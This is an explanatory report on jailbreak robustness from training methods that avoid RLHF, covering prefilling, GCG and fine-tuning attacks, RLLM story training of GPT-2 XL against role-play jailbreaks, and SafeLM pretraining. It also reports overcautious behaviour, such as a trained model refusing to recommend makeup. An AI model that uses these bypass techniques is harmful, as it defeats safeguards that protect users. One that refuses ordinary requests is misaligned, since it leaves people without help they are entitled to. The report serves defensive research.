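# Jailbreak robustness from training methods that avoid RLHF and explicit safety tuning

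## What it means to avoid RLHF and explicit safety tuning

Jailbreak robustness is a language model's ability to keep refusing harmful requests when someone tries to bypass its safeguards. Most models learn to refuse late in training, from human judgements about which answers are better or from written examples of an assistant refusing. A smaller body of research examines whether a model could gain the same resistance instead from its pretraining text, stories, the absence of dangerous material, or rewards that no human labelled. The results are hard to compare, partly because people often use "without RLHF" and "without safety tuning" interchangeably, although they mean different things.

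### From base model to assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. The resulting base model continues text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions, as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplied the right name, then continued with the governor of Florida, stray dates and other web page fragments. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in two sentences.

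That further training is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues next-token prediction on curated pairs of instructions and good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. People compare answers, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the same kind of comparisons, without a reward model. With AI feedback, another model makes the comparisons instead of people. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses no preferences and instead rewards answers that pass a program's check, such as correct solutions to maths problems.

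None of these methods is inherently about safety. For example, researchers used RLHF early on to improve summaries. It becomes safety tuning when developers choose the examples or rewards to make the model refuse harmful requests.

### Jailbreaks and attack success

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what it would decline if asked directly. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) define it formally in *SoK*, a survey of the field. An attacker transforms a harmful request that the model would normally refuse, and a judge, which may be a person, a program or another model, decides whether the response fulfils the original request's intent. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful, so lower is safer. Some papers instead report the share of attempts that fail, as a defence rate. Xu and colleagues warn against relying on ASR alone, since two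 attacks with similar rates may exploit quite different weaknesses.

Three attacks come up often. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses the model's gradients to search for a text suffix that makes it comply. A prefilling attack writes the first words of the model's answer so that the model continues from them. A fine-tuning attack changes the model's weights by further training.

### Why people look for alternatives

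One motive for avoiding RLHF and explicit safety tuning is cost. Lambert mentions preference-data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million, which open projects often cannot afford. The larger motive is that the refusals these methods produce break easily.

A base model can look almost as safe as a chat model if it is forced to begin its answer with a refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared base and chat versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. When these base models were forced to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates dropped to 2.1% and 1.0%.

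Does real safety tuning take that shortcut? To find out, the team paired the 330 instructions with harmful answers. At each position in an answer they measured how far the chat model's predictions had moved from the base model's, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower after them. A little arithmetic shows why that is dangerous. The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token:

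P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Training can reduce the probability of a whole response to zero by reducing only the probability of its first token to zero. The probability of the rest, given that token, stays at 1, so anyone who supplies the first token by hand gets the rest.

When Llama-2-7B-Chat's response was prefilled with five tokens of a harmful answer, the model went on to give harmful content 42.1% of the time. This rose to 57.0% with forty tokens. GCG, which succeeded on 36.5% of HEx-PHI prompts, exploits the same weakness because it usually searches for a suffix that makes an agreeable opening likely. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps, and it changed the model's predictions most for the early tokens.

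Models newer than Llama-2 have the same weakness. *ShallowDefend* (2026) treats shallow alignment as a known fact about current models. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, ran 23 prefilling strategies against 50 open-weight models. When the attacker could try every strategy, the success rate approached 100% on nearly all of the models and reached 75% on Qwen3-Next Thinking, the most resistant of the large models. This count favors the attacker, who gets 115 tries per request. However, the comparison runs without prefilling also allowed 115 tries, and several of the models that prefilling jailbroke had mostly refused in those runs.

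Qi and colleagues attribute the shallowness of safety training to its data. People who write example answers do not write a refusal that follows several sentences of compliance. RLHF scores answers that the model produces, and those seldom begin harmfully once the model has learned to open with an apology. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds an argument based on gradients. After "I cannot", a base model already finds the rest of a refusal easy to predict, and training has little to correct where the model predicts a token confidently. In the idealised version of the argument, if the model gives the right next token a probability above 1 − ε, the squared norm of the softmax derivatives, which scale the learning signal at that position, stays below 2ε. The probabilities they measured were nearer 0.5 than 1, so the theorem describes a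 tendency at best. Still, the argument applies to plain SFT as well as preference training, so a method that drops RLHF but keeps fine-tuning on refusals would have the same problem.

Post-training can also change a model's behavior well past the first few tokens of an answer, though. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless instructions mixed with 256 examples in which a refusal interrupts a harmful answer. The ASR fell from 42.1% to 2.8% for five-token prefilling and from 36.5% to 18.4% for GCG on HEx-PHI, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the model's safety training. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), reordering the safety data for DPO into stages nearly tripled the suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of the answer. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety using automatically checked rewards, and their divergence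 from the base model also stays high well past the opening.

The model's internal state also seems to track harm further into an answer than its behaviour suggests. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn and inserted them partway through an answer. The hidden states at those tokens separated harmful from harmless content more cleanly the further the answer had gone. Shallow safety behaviour seems to come from the usual training recipes, and a fair test of any alternative would have to include better versions of those recipes.

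Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's safety, which is a worry because ordinary customers do it. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) first showed this in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-Chat, using two everyday instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, and its ASR on HEx-PHI rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights, the ASR was 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000. The full fine-tuning run also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 68.6% to 55.0%, so it damaged more than refusals.

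In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), LoRA training on Dolly raised harmfulness scores in Llama-3.1-8B and also in the larger Qwen2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The size of the effect varies widely between models. When Qi and colleagues trained on a dialogue-summary dataset, the ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 1.5% to 23.4%, while that of Gemma-1.1-7B-IT rose from 1.8% to 2.0%.

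Some researchers conclude that developers should address safety earlier in training. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Pretraining* that unsafe patterns are very hard to remove once a model has learned them in pretraining, and that alignment only hides them. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) worry in *Beyond Safe Data* that safety work confined to post-training changes a model's behaviour but not its underlying capabilities.

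The repair experiments by Guo and colleagues partly support this. After the 100-example run, ten safety examples brought the ASR back to 0%. Copying the safe model's final-layer activations into the damaged model restored 96.9% of its margin in favour of refusing. So the harmful knowledge had survived safety tuning, as Maini and colleagues would expect, but the model's internal signal for refusal had also survived the damage. The failure was in the late step that turns this signal into a refusal. Whether pretraining can make that step more robust is an open empirical question.

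### Two claims and three questions

"No RLHF" describes where the training signal comes from, while "no explicit safety tuning" describes what the data contain and when the model is trained on them. Either can be true without the other. Guo and colleagues built one of their test models by fine-tuning on roughly 10,000 harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal written by GPT-4o. This is very explicit safety tuning, but it uses no human preferences or reward model, so a model accurately described as "robust without RLHF" could still have been trained on thousands of refusals. Conversely, RLHF for summaries uses human feedback but no refusals.

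Whether a method avoids RLHF and explicit safety tuning depends on who or what supplies the training signal, whether the data show refusals of harmful requests, and at which training stage those refusals enter.

| Method | Source of the signal | Refusals in the data? | Stage | What it avoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF for harmlessness | Human comparisons, through a reward model | Yes, as preferred answers | Post-training | Neither |
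| AI feedback for harmlessness | Another model's comparisons | Yes, as preferred answers | Post-training | Human labels only |
| SFT on written refusals | Whoever wrote the answers, person or model | Yes | Post-training | RLHF |
| Stories about a good AI, then refusal exercises | The author of the stories and exercises | Yes, in the exercises | Post-training | RLHF |
| Refusals inside pretraining text | A model that rewrites harmful web pages | Yes | Pretraining | RLHF; safety tuning by date only |
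| Removal of dangerous documents | A filter that decides what to drop | No | Pretraining | Both |

AI feedback is the easiest borderline case to classify, because it replaces the human labeller but doesn't change the content or timing of safety tuning. Human feedback may also still influence training indirectly, since the judging model may have learned its own preferences through RLHF. Refusals written by GPT-4o may carry the same indirect influence.

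Training on stories is harder to classify. In the 2024 GPT-2 XL experiments, researchers trained a pretrained base model on stories about an AI that reforms, and then on questions and answers in which the AI declines. The stories are unusual, but the question-and-answer training is ordinary safety tuning and could entirely account for any robustness.

Refusals in pretraining text fall outside safety tuning only because this report defines safety tuning as training done after pretraining. Maini and colleagues turned harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines and explains why, and mixed them into the pretraining data. It would be inaccurate to describe a model trained on this data as "without refusal training". Moving refusals into pretraining might help a good deal if the problem with safety tuning is that it comes last and only superficially changes what the model has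 already learned. But if the problem is that models learn a stock phrase, that phrase could be just as brittle when learned earlier.

Removing dangerous documents meets both conditions, but developers usually put the model through some post-training before they test it, and standard instruction data often include refusals. For example, the fine-tuning mixture that Li and colleagues used contains two safety datasets. The three questions therefore have to cover the whole history of the model under attack, including the parts a paper treats as routine.

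Even base models refuse some harmful requests. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models 100 harmful instructions and counted the answers that opened with a stock refusal phrase. The base models refused 48% on average, against 90% for their chat versions. Two of the three, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, came out after ChatGPT, so their pretraining text may well have included ChatGPT's refusals, and developers now often filter that text or add synthetic instruction data. But LLaMA 1 7B, whose web data predate ChatGPT, also refused about half. Some refusal behavior apparently comes from ordinary text, so a new training method should be credited only with what it adds to the base model.

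### Three reasons an attack can fail

An attack may produce nothing harmful because the model declines, lacks the knowledge that the request calls for, or is too weak to answer most requests coherently. A judge of the kind that Xu and colleagues describe checks only whether the response fulfils the request, so each of these failures lowers the ASR by the same amount. Their definition of a jailbreak also assumes a request that the model would normally refuse. A base model that complies when asked directly has no refusal to bypass, and an attack can't extract an answer that the model never learned.

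A model that is too weak to answer a harmful request can appear to be refusing it. LLaMA 1 7B sometimes just repeated the instruction, and when Kissane and colleagues steered it towards refusing, it often claimed that it did not understand or could not help, which they call an "incompetent refusal". In the discussion under their post, one participant tested Pythia 12B, an older open model trained on a known collection of text. It refused 13% of harmful requests and often wrote nonsense. With a system prompt describing a helpful, detailed and polite assistant, it refused all of them, many incompetently, so a script that counts refusal phrases would have given it a perfect score. This problem matters because much of the research on alternatives uses models with under two billion parameters.

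Missing knowledge is a more legitimate reason for an attack to fail, and sometimes it is the goal, but removing knowledge can also make a model less accurate on safe questions. Li and colleagues measured this tradeoff in an invented medical world where the only harmful statements are those that name a compound to use for causing a bad outcome. When they deleted only those statements from the training data, prefilling attacks still succeeded 30.6% of the time, because the model could work backwards from harmless facts about side effects. Deleting every mention of a bad outcome brought the success rate close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

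Further testing can distinguish the three cases. Prefilling the start of the response may get a model that declines to comply, but it cannot extract facts the model never learned, although an attacker might supply those in the prompt or through fine-tuning. A model that is simply weak will also fail harmless questions of similar difficulty, in which case a low ASR is very little evidence of safety.

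## GPT-2 XL trained on stories about an AI that reforms

In February and March 2024, Miguel de Guzman published three forum posts about making GPT-2 XL resist jailbreaks by training it on stories. GPT-2 XL is a small base model, with 1.5 billion parameters, that OpenAI released in 2019. In the stories, an AI turns evil, then learns to control its darker side and use it for good. De Guzman called the method Reinforcement Learning using Layered Morphology (RLLM). He reported that version 3 withstood 1,017 of 1,500 jailbreak attempts, or 67.8%.

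He avoided human feedback on purpose. When he introduced RLLM in December 2023, he argued that RLHF lets developers pass their biases on to a model through the people who judge its answers. He also expected artificial general intelligence within three years, so he wanted a method that at least 10,000 researchers could repeat, using training material written in ordinary language.

### Ten rounds of fine-tuning

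De Guzman fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on one dataset, fine-tuned the resulting model on the next, and continued until he had used all ten. He wrote the procedure as a formula:

Y_compressed = C10(C9(… C2(C1(Y, X1), X2) …, X9), X10)

Here Y is the original model, X1 to X10 are the datasets, and C1 to C10 are the rounds of training. C1 trains Y on X1, C2 trains the result on X2, and so on. De Guzman calls each round "compression", but the model stays the same size.

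Each round made one pass through its dataset, updating all the model's weights after every 32 examples. The first dataset held 500 stories, so if each story counted as one example, the first round had only about 16 updates.

"Morphology" normally means the study of how words are formed. De Guzman uses it for a pattern that a dataset repeats in many variations, because he believes that models favour the patterns they meet most often. Each dataset has one such pattern:

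- X1: an AI, named simply "AI", becomes evil.
- X2: the same AI gains control of its evil intentions and uses them for good.
- X3: a malfunctioning AI turns to physics and the psychology of Carl Jung, and learns that chaos can bring opportunities.
- X4 and X5: an AI faces an ethical dilemma and accepts first the "feminine" and then the "masculine" aspects of its training data.
- X6 and X7: an AI accepts all these sides of itself and puts them to good use. De Guzman describes the two datasets in almost the same words.
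- X8: a character called "Aligned AI" answers questions ethically and transparently.
- X9: Aligned AI answers a wider range of questions, at greater length.
- X10: Aligned AI refuses to answer questions that are weird, wrong or ambiguous.

Despite having "reinforcement learning" in its name, RLLM only trains the model to predict the next token of a fixed text, as in pretraining. There are no rewards, and the model writes no answers during training. *Unlocking Ethical AI and Improving Jailbreak Defenses* (2025), De Guzman's later account of the method, describes every round as fine-tuning on a new dataset, without labels for individual responses.

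RLLM avoids RLHF, at least directly. De Guzman generated the first version's 24 datasets mainly with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models and reviewed little of the data. He acknowledged that any biases from GPT-3.5's tuning would carry over. If the ten datasets of version 3 came from the same source, human feedback may have influenced GPT-2 XL indirectly.

Whether RLLM avoids safety tuning is much less clear. The model is trained on the refusals in X10 after pretraining, in the last round before testing. In De Guzman's original description, Aligned AI refuses odd questions, not harmful ones, and he said he had not designed the data or the code with jailbreaks in mind. But in *Unlocking Ethical AI and Improving Jailbreak Defenses*, he writes that Aligned AI "refuses harmful or ambiguous queries" in the last three datasets, and he lists refusing harmful prompts among the goals of training. By that description,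 RLLM ends with ordinary safety tuning.

### Version 3 against three role-play prompts

De Guzman tested version 3 with adapted versions of three popular jailbreaks: BetterDAN, AIM and Oppo. These jailbreaks require only the ability to type a prompt, and they cost almost nothing to run. BetterDAN asks for a second answer from a character without restrictions. AIM casts the model as an amoral chatbot in a story, and Oppo has it play an AI that says the opposite of what it normally would. In the main test, all three prompts asked whether the model would kill humans. The AIM and Oppo prompts also supplied the first few words of the reply, so they were also mild prefilling attacks.

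He ran each prompt 500 times at a temperature of 0.7, so the answers varied between runs. He read the answers himself to decide which attacks had failed, and some of his published examples are ambiguous. By his count, version 3 resisted 344 BetterDAN attempts (68.8%), 335 AIM attempts (67%) and 338 Oppo attempts (67.6%).

The closeness of these three rates is weaker evidence of a general defence than an analysis on de Guzman's website suggests, because the attacks are so similar. All three ask the same question and mention Aligned AI, the name of the character in the last three datasets. GPT-2 XL has no built-in assistant persona, so the name alone might prompt the kind of answer it had just learned to give. A fairer test of generality would change the request and leave out the name.

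When De Guzman changed the request so that Oppo asked for something offensive, the defence rate fell to 33.4%, about half the earlier rate. He attributed the drop to the open-ended wording.

Small changes to the question lowered the rate of acceptable answers even without a jailbreak. Asked directly whether it would kill humans, version 3 gave an acceptable answer 483 times out of 500 (96.6%). This fell to 457 (91.4%) when de Guzman left out the word "humans", and to 399 (79.8%) when he asked whether it would lie or cheat or kill. He speculated that the model has to search harder for an ethical response when the question is less direct or contains more ideas. The model may also have learned good answers to only a fairly narrow range of questions.

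None of these prompts include requests for dangerous help. An output in which GPT-2 XL threatens to kill humans expresses a bad intention, but it doesn't give anyone usable instructions. The tests therefore measure whether the model's outputs stay consistent with its ethical character under pressure. HEx-PHI, by contrast, contains harmful instructions, and a model that complied with them would give an attacker something useful.

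De Guzman contrasted version 3 with five much larger models that BetterDAN had broken, including ChatGPT 3.5, Gemini-Pro and Llama-2-70B. On *Research*, the index page of his website, he still presents the experiment as a case of a small model outperforming frontier models with RLHF. The comparison doesn't support that, because for the larger models he offered individual chats, not defence rates over hundreds of attempts. One successful chat shows only that an attack can work, and attacks also succeeded against version 3 483 times.

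It is also unclear how much version 3 could do besides refuse. When de Guzman asked for help buying makeup, it offered to discuss the legal and ethical side of cosmetic purchases but would not recommend any. Asked whether it could turn water into a solid, it said the task would be slow and difficult and would need specialised equipment. At a temperature near zero, where a model almost always gives its most likely answer, it responded to a question about income inequality only by thanking the user. De Guzman had noticed similar behaviour in the first version of RLLM, which he compared to a grumpy older man.

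These answers look a lot like the incompetent refusals that Kissane and colleagues saw in LLaMA 1 7B, so version 3 may have produced some of its successful defences without recognising any harm.

The model kept at least some of its abilities after the training, though. De Guzman gave it a puzzle about a character who finds a transparent bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". Version 3 correctly completed the sentence about what she believes is inside 72 times out of 100, against 55 out of 200 for the original GPT-2 XL. This is only one puzzle, and although he also tried to run MMLU, a broad knowledge test, he stopped when he found that it would take his laptop about 58 days.

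### Moving the stories and adding more

De Guzman suspected that version 3 owed its resistance to the first two datasets, about the AI that turns evil and then reforms. For version 7 he kept the same ten datasets but moved these two from steps 1 and 2 to steps 4 and 5. He thought this might work better, since the stories would come closer to the end of training.

For version 10 he returned to the original order and added 167 stories about the AI turning bad to the first dataset, bringing it to 667. The table shows how many attempts he counted as defended, where he reported a figure.

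| Prompt | Version 3 | Version 7 | Version 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question about killing humans | 483 of 500 (96.6%) | 195 of 200 (97.5%) | – |
| BetterDAN, same question | 344 of 500 (68.8%) | 104 of 200 (52%) | 135 of 200 (67.5%) |
| AIM, same question | 335 of 500 (67%) | – | – |
| Oppo, same question | 338 of 500 (67.6%) | – | – |
| Oppo, asking for something offensive | 33.4% | 29 of 200 (14.5%) | 115 of 200 (57.5%) |

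Version 7 did worse than version 3 on both jailbreaks, by 16.8 percentage points on BetterDAN and 18.9 on Oppo. Without a jailbreak, the two models answered the direct question in the same words at near-zero temperature, and de Guzman found their answers to 35 general prompts almost identical. He concluded that jailbreaks can reveal differences that ordinary questions miss, which seems right and is probably the experiment's most useful lesson.

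He also concluded that the stories about evil and reform work best at the start of training. An analysis on his website goes further and calls them "causally responsible" for the resistance. Version 7 can't establish that, because it contains the same stories as version 3. Moving them also brought three other datasets forward, so the new order might have hurt the model for reasons unrelated to evil or reform. Order can matter in any staged fine-tuning, since each round starts from the previous round's weights and may overwrite what the model learned earlier. The most direct test would be to train a model without the two datasets.

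Still, the result counts against the simplest alternative, which is that the refusals in the last dataset alone explain the robustness. Versions 3 and 7 finished with the same five rounds, including all three question-and-answer datasets, yet they behaved differently under attack. Either the earlier rounds had a lasting effect or the difference came from chance variation between training runs. De Guzman reported only one trained model for each version, so we can't tell which.

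Version 10 added more stories about harm, and the defence rate rose by 24.1 points on Oppo but barely moved on BetterDAN. This complicates the idea that learning about harm early protects a model, because more of these stories should then have helped against both attacks. De Guzman suggested that the new stories had reduced the range of offensive things the model might say without affecting much else. He decided that stories about the AI turning bad were not enough and that he should also add stories about its reform.

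That is a reasonable next step, but if each story is a single training example, 167 stories add only about five weight updates. Such a large and specific effect from so few updates would be surprising. It could be real, but a second training run would need to reproduce it before it could support a theory.

### De Guzman's explanation

De Guzman theorises that a model must learn about harm to resist it. He takes this from Jung, who held that everyone has a "shadow", a side capable of violence and malice, and that people gain self-control by recognising it rather than denying it. In his account, the model learns about its shadow from X1 and how to manage it from X2. He expected models trained only on harmless data to fail, because some people will always attack them and the models would not recognise the danger.

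The idea makes some sense apart from the psychology, since a model can't reliably decline harmful requests if it can't tell which requests are harmful. But GPT-2 XL had already learned about violence from web text before de Guzman trained it, and it still gave him many violent answers, so knowledge of harm was not enough. RLLM added a character who knows about harm and rejects it, followed by examples of that character answering questions politely and declining some of them. The experiments don't separate the effect of the dark stories from the effect of the training that followed.

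In his post on version 3, De Guzman said that he did not know why the method had made GPT-2 XL more resistant, and asked readers for suggestions. A year later, *Unlocking Ethical AI and Improving Jailbreak Defenses* still offers only possible explanations, including that the datasets create safeguards that depend on one another and that the sequence resembles human moral development.

Another of his explanations is that RLLM updates every weight, leaving no unaligned part of the network for an attacker to exploit. He worried that leaving even 2% of the weights unchanged might eventually undo the alignment of the rest. This is the easiest part of the theory to doubt, because changing a weight doesn't necessarily make it safe. Full fine-tuning, which also updates every weight, removed most of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's refusals in the experiment by Guo and colleagues.

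De Guzman's own work contains a counterexample to the idea that updating all the weights closes off every route to bad behaviour. *An examination of GPT-2′s boring yet effective glitch*, from April 2024, looks at "glitch tokens", rare entries in GPT-2's vocabulary that make the model produce long strings of nonsense about games and mythology. He gave version 3 two prompts made of such tokens, 200 times each, and it malfunctioned every time. Glitch tokens aren't jailbreaks, since the prompts don't ask for anything harmful, but they still triggered bad behaviour after the training.

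At near-zero temperature, versions 3 and 7 refused BetterDAN in almost the same words. Version 7's refusal was that helping to kill someone would violate its ethical code, and version 3's was that it would violate its ethical alignment and also have severe consequences. De Guzman speculated that the stronger argument went with the higher defence rate. The analysis on his website interprets the difference in wording as the difference between internalised ethics and following rules. A few words are weak evidence for his view of how the model reasons, especially because the model learned to talk about ethics by imitating text about ethics.

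### Objections from readers

Two good objections came up in the short discussion under the version 3 post. One commenter questioned whether a jailbreak undoes safety training and exposes the base model, since jailbroken chat models still behave like assistants rather than base models, even in their quirks. When the commenter asked a jailbroken GPT-4 for a poem that did not rhyme, it kept writing rhymes, as GPT-4 did without the jailbreak.

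The commenter concluded that a jailbreak turns the helpful character into its harmful opposite. People on the forum call this the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's villainous double in Nintendo's games. If the reversal is that simple, it may depend on very few of the model's parameters.

De Guzman replied that he hadn't been thinking about RLHF in particular. He thought jailbreaks show that safety training doesn't scale, not that they erase it. In his view, role-play is so common in training text that models can't defend against it, and both good and bad characters are spread across the entire network. He therefore thought it was important to train the whole network.

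The commenter answered that the whole network can influence an output even when something small and simple makes the decisive difference. Fine-tuning the whole network would change that small part too, so RLLM's success would not show that misbehaviour is spread across the network. De Guzman maintained that a personality, unlike a single memory, needs the whole network to support it.

The later evidence mostly supports the commenter. The single-layer repair by Guo and colleagues suggests that refusal can depend on a fairly small part of a model, although they worked on a modern chat model, not GPT-2 XL.

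Version 10, which was trained on more stories of the AI turning bad, resisted Oppo better. This is some evidence against the idea that RLLM makes a model more vulnerable to Oppo. RLLM might do so because it gives the model a strong, consistent character called Aligned AI, and Oppo explicitly asks for that character's opposite. X1 also supplies a ready-made evil version. The Version 10 result comes from one training run, so it justifies further investigation but does not rule out the added vulnerability.

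The commenter also objected that GPT-2 is too weak to support conclusions about RLHF. According to the commenter, OpenAI built GPT-3 partly because RLHF did not work well enough on GPT-2 to study, and smarter models tend to represent things in simpler ways. De Guzman promised to keep this in mind, but he thought people underestimate GPT-2 XL. He had said in the post that he hoped someone would test RLLM on a state-of-the-art model.

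Results from GPT-2 XL may not carry over to much larger models, and this objection seems hard to answer. A method might work on a small model because the model can produce little else once it has learned a new style of answer. A much larger model has learned far more and can imitate many more characters, so a few thousand stories might change it less. But the stories might instead work better on a larger model that can track the plot. Experiments on GPT-2 XL can't determine which would happen.

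De Guzman's 2025 rewrite of the explanation, first produced with help from the model DeepSeek R1, drew a blunter response from a reader, who called it "way overhyped". The reader did not object to fine-tuning itself, but said that it did not address the open problems in teaching a model human values, such as how people could trust an AI to decide cases on which people themselves disagree.

De Guzman agreed that the rewrite was full of hype and said he wasn't certain his method worked. In its defence, he said he had also used it to produce versions of GPT-2 XL that feared ice cream, wanted to maximise paperclips or behaved like a kind of god. These results are good evidence that training on a sequence of datasets can give a small model a lasting character. They are less encouraging as evidence about ethics, because the method apparently instils a fear of ice cream as readily as a respect for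 human life.

### No replication so far

De Guzman has since developed a broader theory, the Synthetic State Hypothesis, that enough examples of experiences in an environment create a "synthetic state" in a model. On his website, he reinterprets the 2024 experiments in these terms but relies on the same counts. He also acknowledges that nobody has shown that RLLM works on larger models, or that the states are anything more than sophisticated pattern matching.

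The index on *Research*, which runs into 2026, lists no replication of the jailbreak results and no new jailbreak test of RLLM. The most recent paper it lists, *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026), which de Guzman co-authored, covers a different method, intended to detect hidden misbehaviour in Llama-3.3-70B. De Guzman also ran the ten steps on Phi-1.5, another small model, and published the results as *Phi 1.5 RLLMv3 1*, but his stated aim was to make the model's outputs more coherent and polite.

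Researchers can check the original result without repeating the training, because the collection *RLLMv3.2 10* contains the saved GPT-2 XL model from each of the ten steps of version 3. They could attack the model from step 7, which was fine-tuned only on stories, and the model from step 10, which was also fine-tuned on examples of Aligned AI answering questions and refusing some of them.

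## Pretraining on rewritten web text, refusals and moral lessons

De Guzman trained GPT-2 XL on stories only after pretraining, whereas Maini and colleagues put moral lessons into pretraining itself. For their 1.7-billion-parameter SafeLM models, they scored web text for harm, rewrote much of the harmful part and marked unsafe passages with a warning token. They describe SafeLM on their project page as "natively safe before any RLHF". In their NeurIPS 2025 abstract, they report that safety pretraining cut the attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4%.

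The case for native safety rests on a test of the base model, while the 8.4% comes from a model that had also gone through ordinary safety tuning.

### Scoring and rewriting the web

SafeLM uses the architecture and training settings of SmolLM2, an open family of small models. It also starts from the same kinds of text: educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic articles.

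Maini and colleagues first had GPT-4o-mini score a sample of web pages from 0 to 5 and give a short reason for each score. A page scores 0 if it suits any audience. Pages with mild profanity score 1, and those with stereotypes or non-graphic sexual content score 3. Pages that encourage self-harm or describe illegal activity in detail score 4, and those with violent threats or instructions for illegal acts score 5.

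This scale mostly measures how unsuitable a text is for the public, so a dry technical passage could score low and still help someone build a weapon. A follow-up paper by several of the same researchers acknowledges that biological weapons and cybersecurity would probably need extra work.

The team scored the rest of the data with two cheaper classifiers, Qwen 2.5-7B with the same scoring instructions and a small text-embedding model fine-tuned on labelled examples. They kept the higher of the two scores, which catches more unsafe text but also flags more harmless text. Some of the models they tried were much too cautious. Llama 3.1-8B, for example, gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure.

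Llama 3.1-8B then rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 to keep their information but explain what was sensitive about it. Its instructions were to use formats such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a conversation between parent and child, usually for middle-school students. Every sentence had to be safe even out of context. For example, one original page was a bare listing for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains the racism behind it. The resulting dataset, SafeWeb, contains about 100 billion tokens.

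The team turned pages with scores of 4 or 5 into refusal dialogues, in which the speaker who declines may also suggest an alternative. They often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as student and teacher, so the refusals don't all look like chatbot transcripts. They call this dataset RefuseWeb.

The last dataset, Moral Education, consists of those dialogues rewritten as articles like those on educational websites. The articles keep the reasons for refusing but drop the dialogue format. In principle, this could teach the model something more general than a stock reply.

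### The warning token and SafeBeam

Labelling bad text during pretraining is an older idea. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, called their version conditional training. They scored each sentence of the training text with a toxicity classifier, put a "good" marker before acceptable sentences and a "bad" marker before the rest, and then pretrained as usual. To get clean text from the finished model, they prompted it with the "good" marker.

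They preferred this to deleting toxic text because deletion wastes data and can make a model less capable. Their models were tiny by current standards, with 124 million parameters and 3.3 billion training tokens. Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score of the models' output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It also worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same kind of labels, and the advantage held under an automated search for prompts that would provoke toxic text.

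That search was the study's closest equivalent to jailbreaking. The models were not acting as assistants and had no requests to refuse, so the results measure offensive language, not compliance with harmful requests.

SafeLM has only one marker, a warning token. Maini and colleagues inserted it at random positions in unsafe text, at a rate of 5%, and never in safe text. They also tried 3% and 10%, but 5% gave the lowest ASR. A model trained this way learns to assign the token a higher probability when the preceding text looks unsafe, so that probability can serve as a built-in harm detector.

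SafeBeam uses this detector while the model writes an answer. It is a variant of beam search, which keeps several partial answers at once, called beams, and repeatedly extends the most probable ones. At each step, SafeBeam does the following:

1. It extends every beam with several likely next tokens, which produces a larger pool of candidates.
2. For each candidate y, it looks one token ahead and computes p(warning token | y), the probability that the warning token would come next.
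3. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest values.
4. From the remaining half, it keeps the k candidates that the model considers most probable overall, where k is the number of beams.

SafeBeam's cut is relative, so it always keeps half the candidates and discards the rest, even if all of them are harmless or all are harmful. It can steer towards a refusal only if at least one candidate is already heading towards one.

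SafeBeam also helps only if whoever runs the model uses it. A company that hosts SafeLM can apply it for every user, but someone who downloads the weights can switch to ordinary decoding and remove any robustness SafeBeam adds.

### The test of the base model

Maini and colleagues tested SafeLM before any further training by turning standard harmful requests into the beginnings of texts for a base model to complete. A classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, judged the completions, counting only clear and substantial examples of the harmful behaviour. The ASR was 44% for the standard base model and 11% for the safety-pretrained one.

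This is the paper's best evidence that pretraining alone can make a model safer, because neither model had gone through post-training. The large difference is hard to attribute to a general loss of ability, since the models scored about the same on ordinary benchmarks.

However, the test used only direct prompts, with no disguised requests, optimized suffixes or pre-written openings to a compliant answer. It shows that SafeLM is less likely to continue harmful text by default, which is useful, but it doesn't measure whether a jailbreak can overcome that default.

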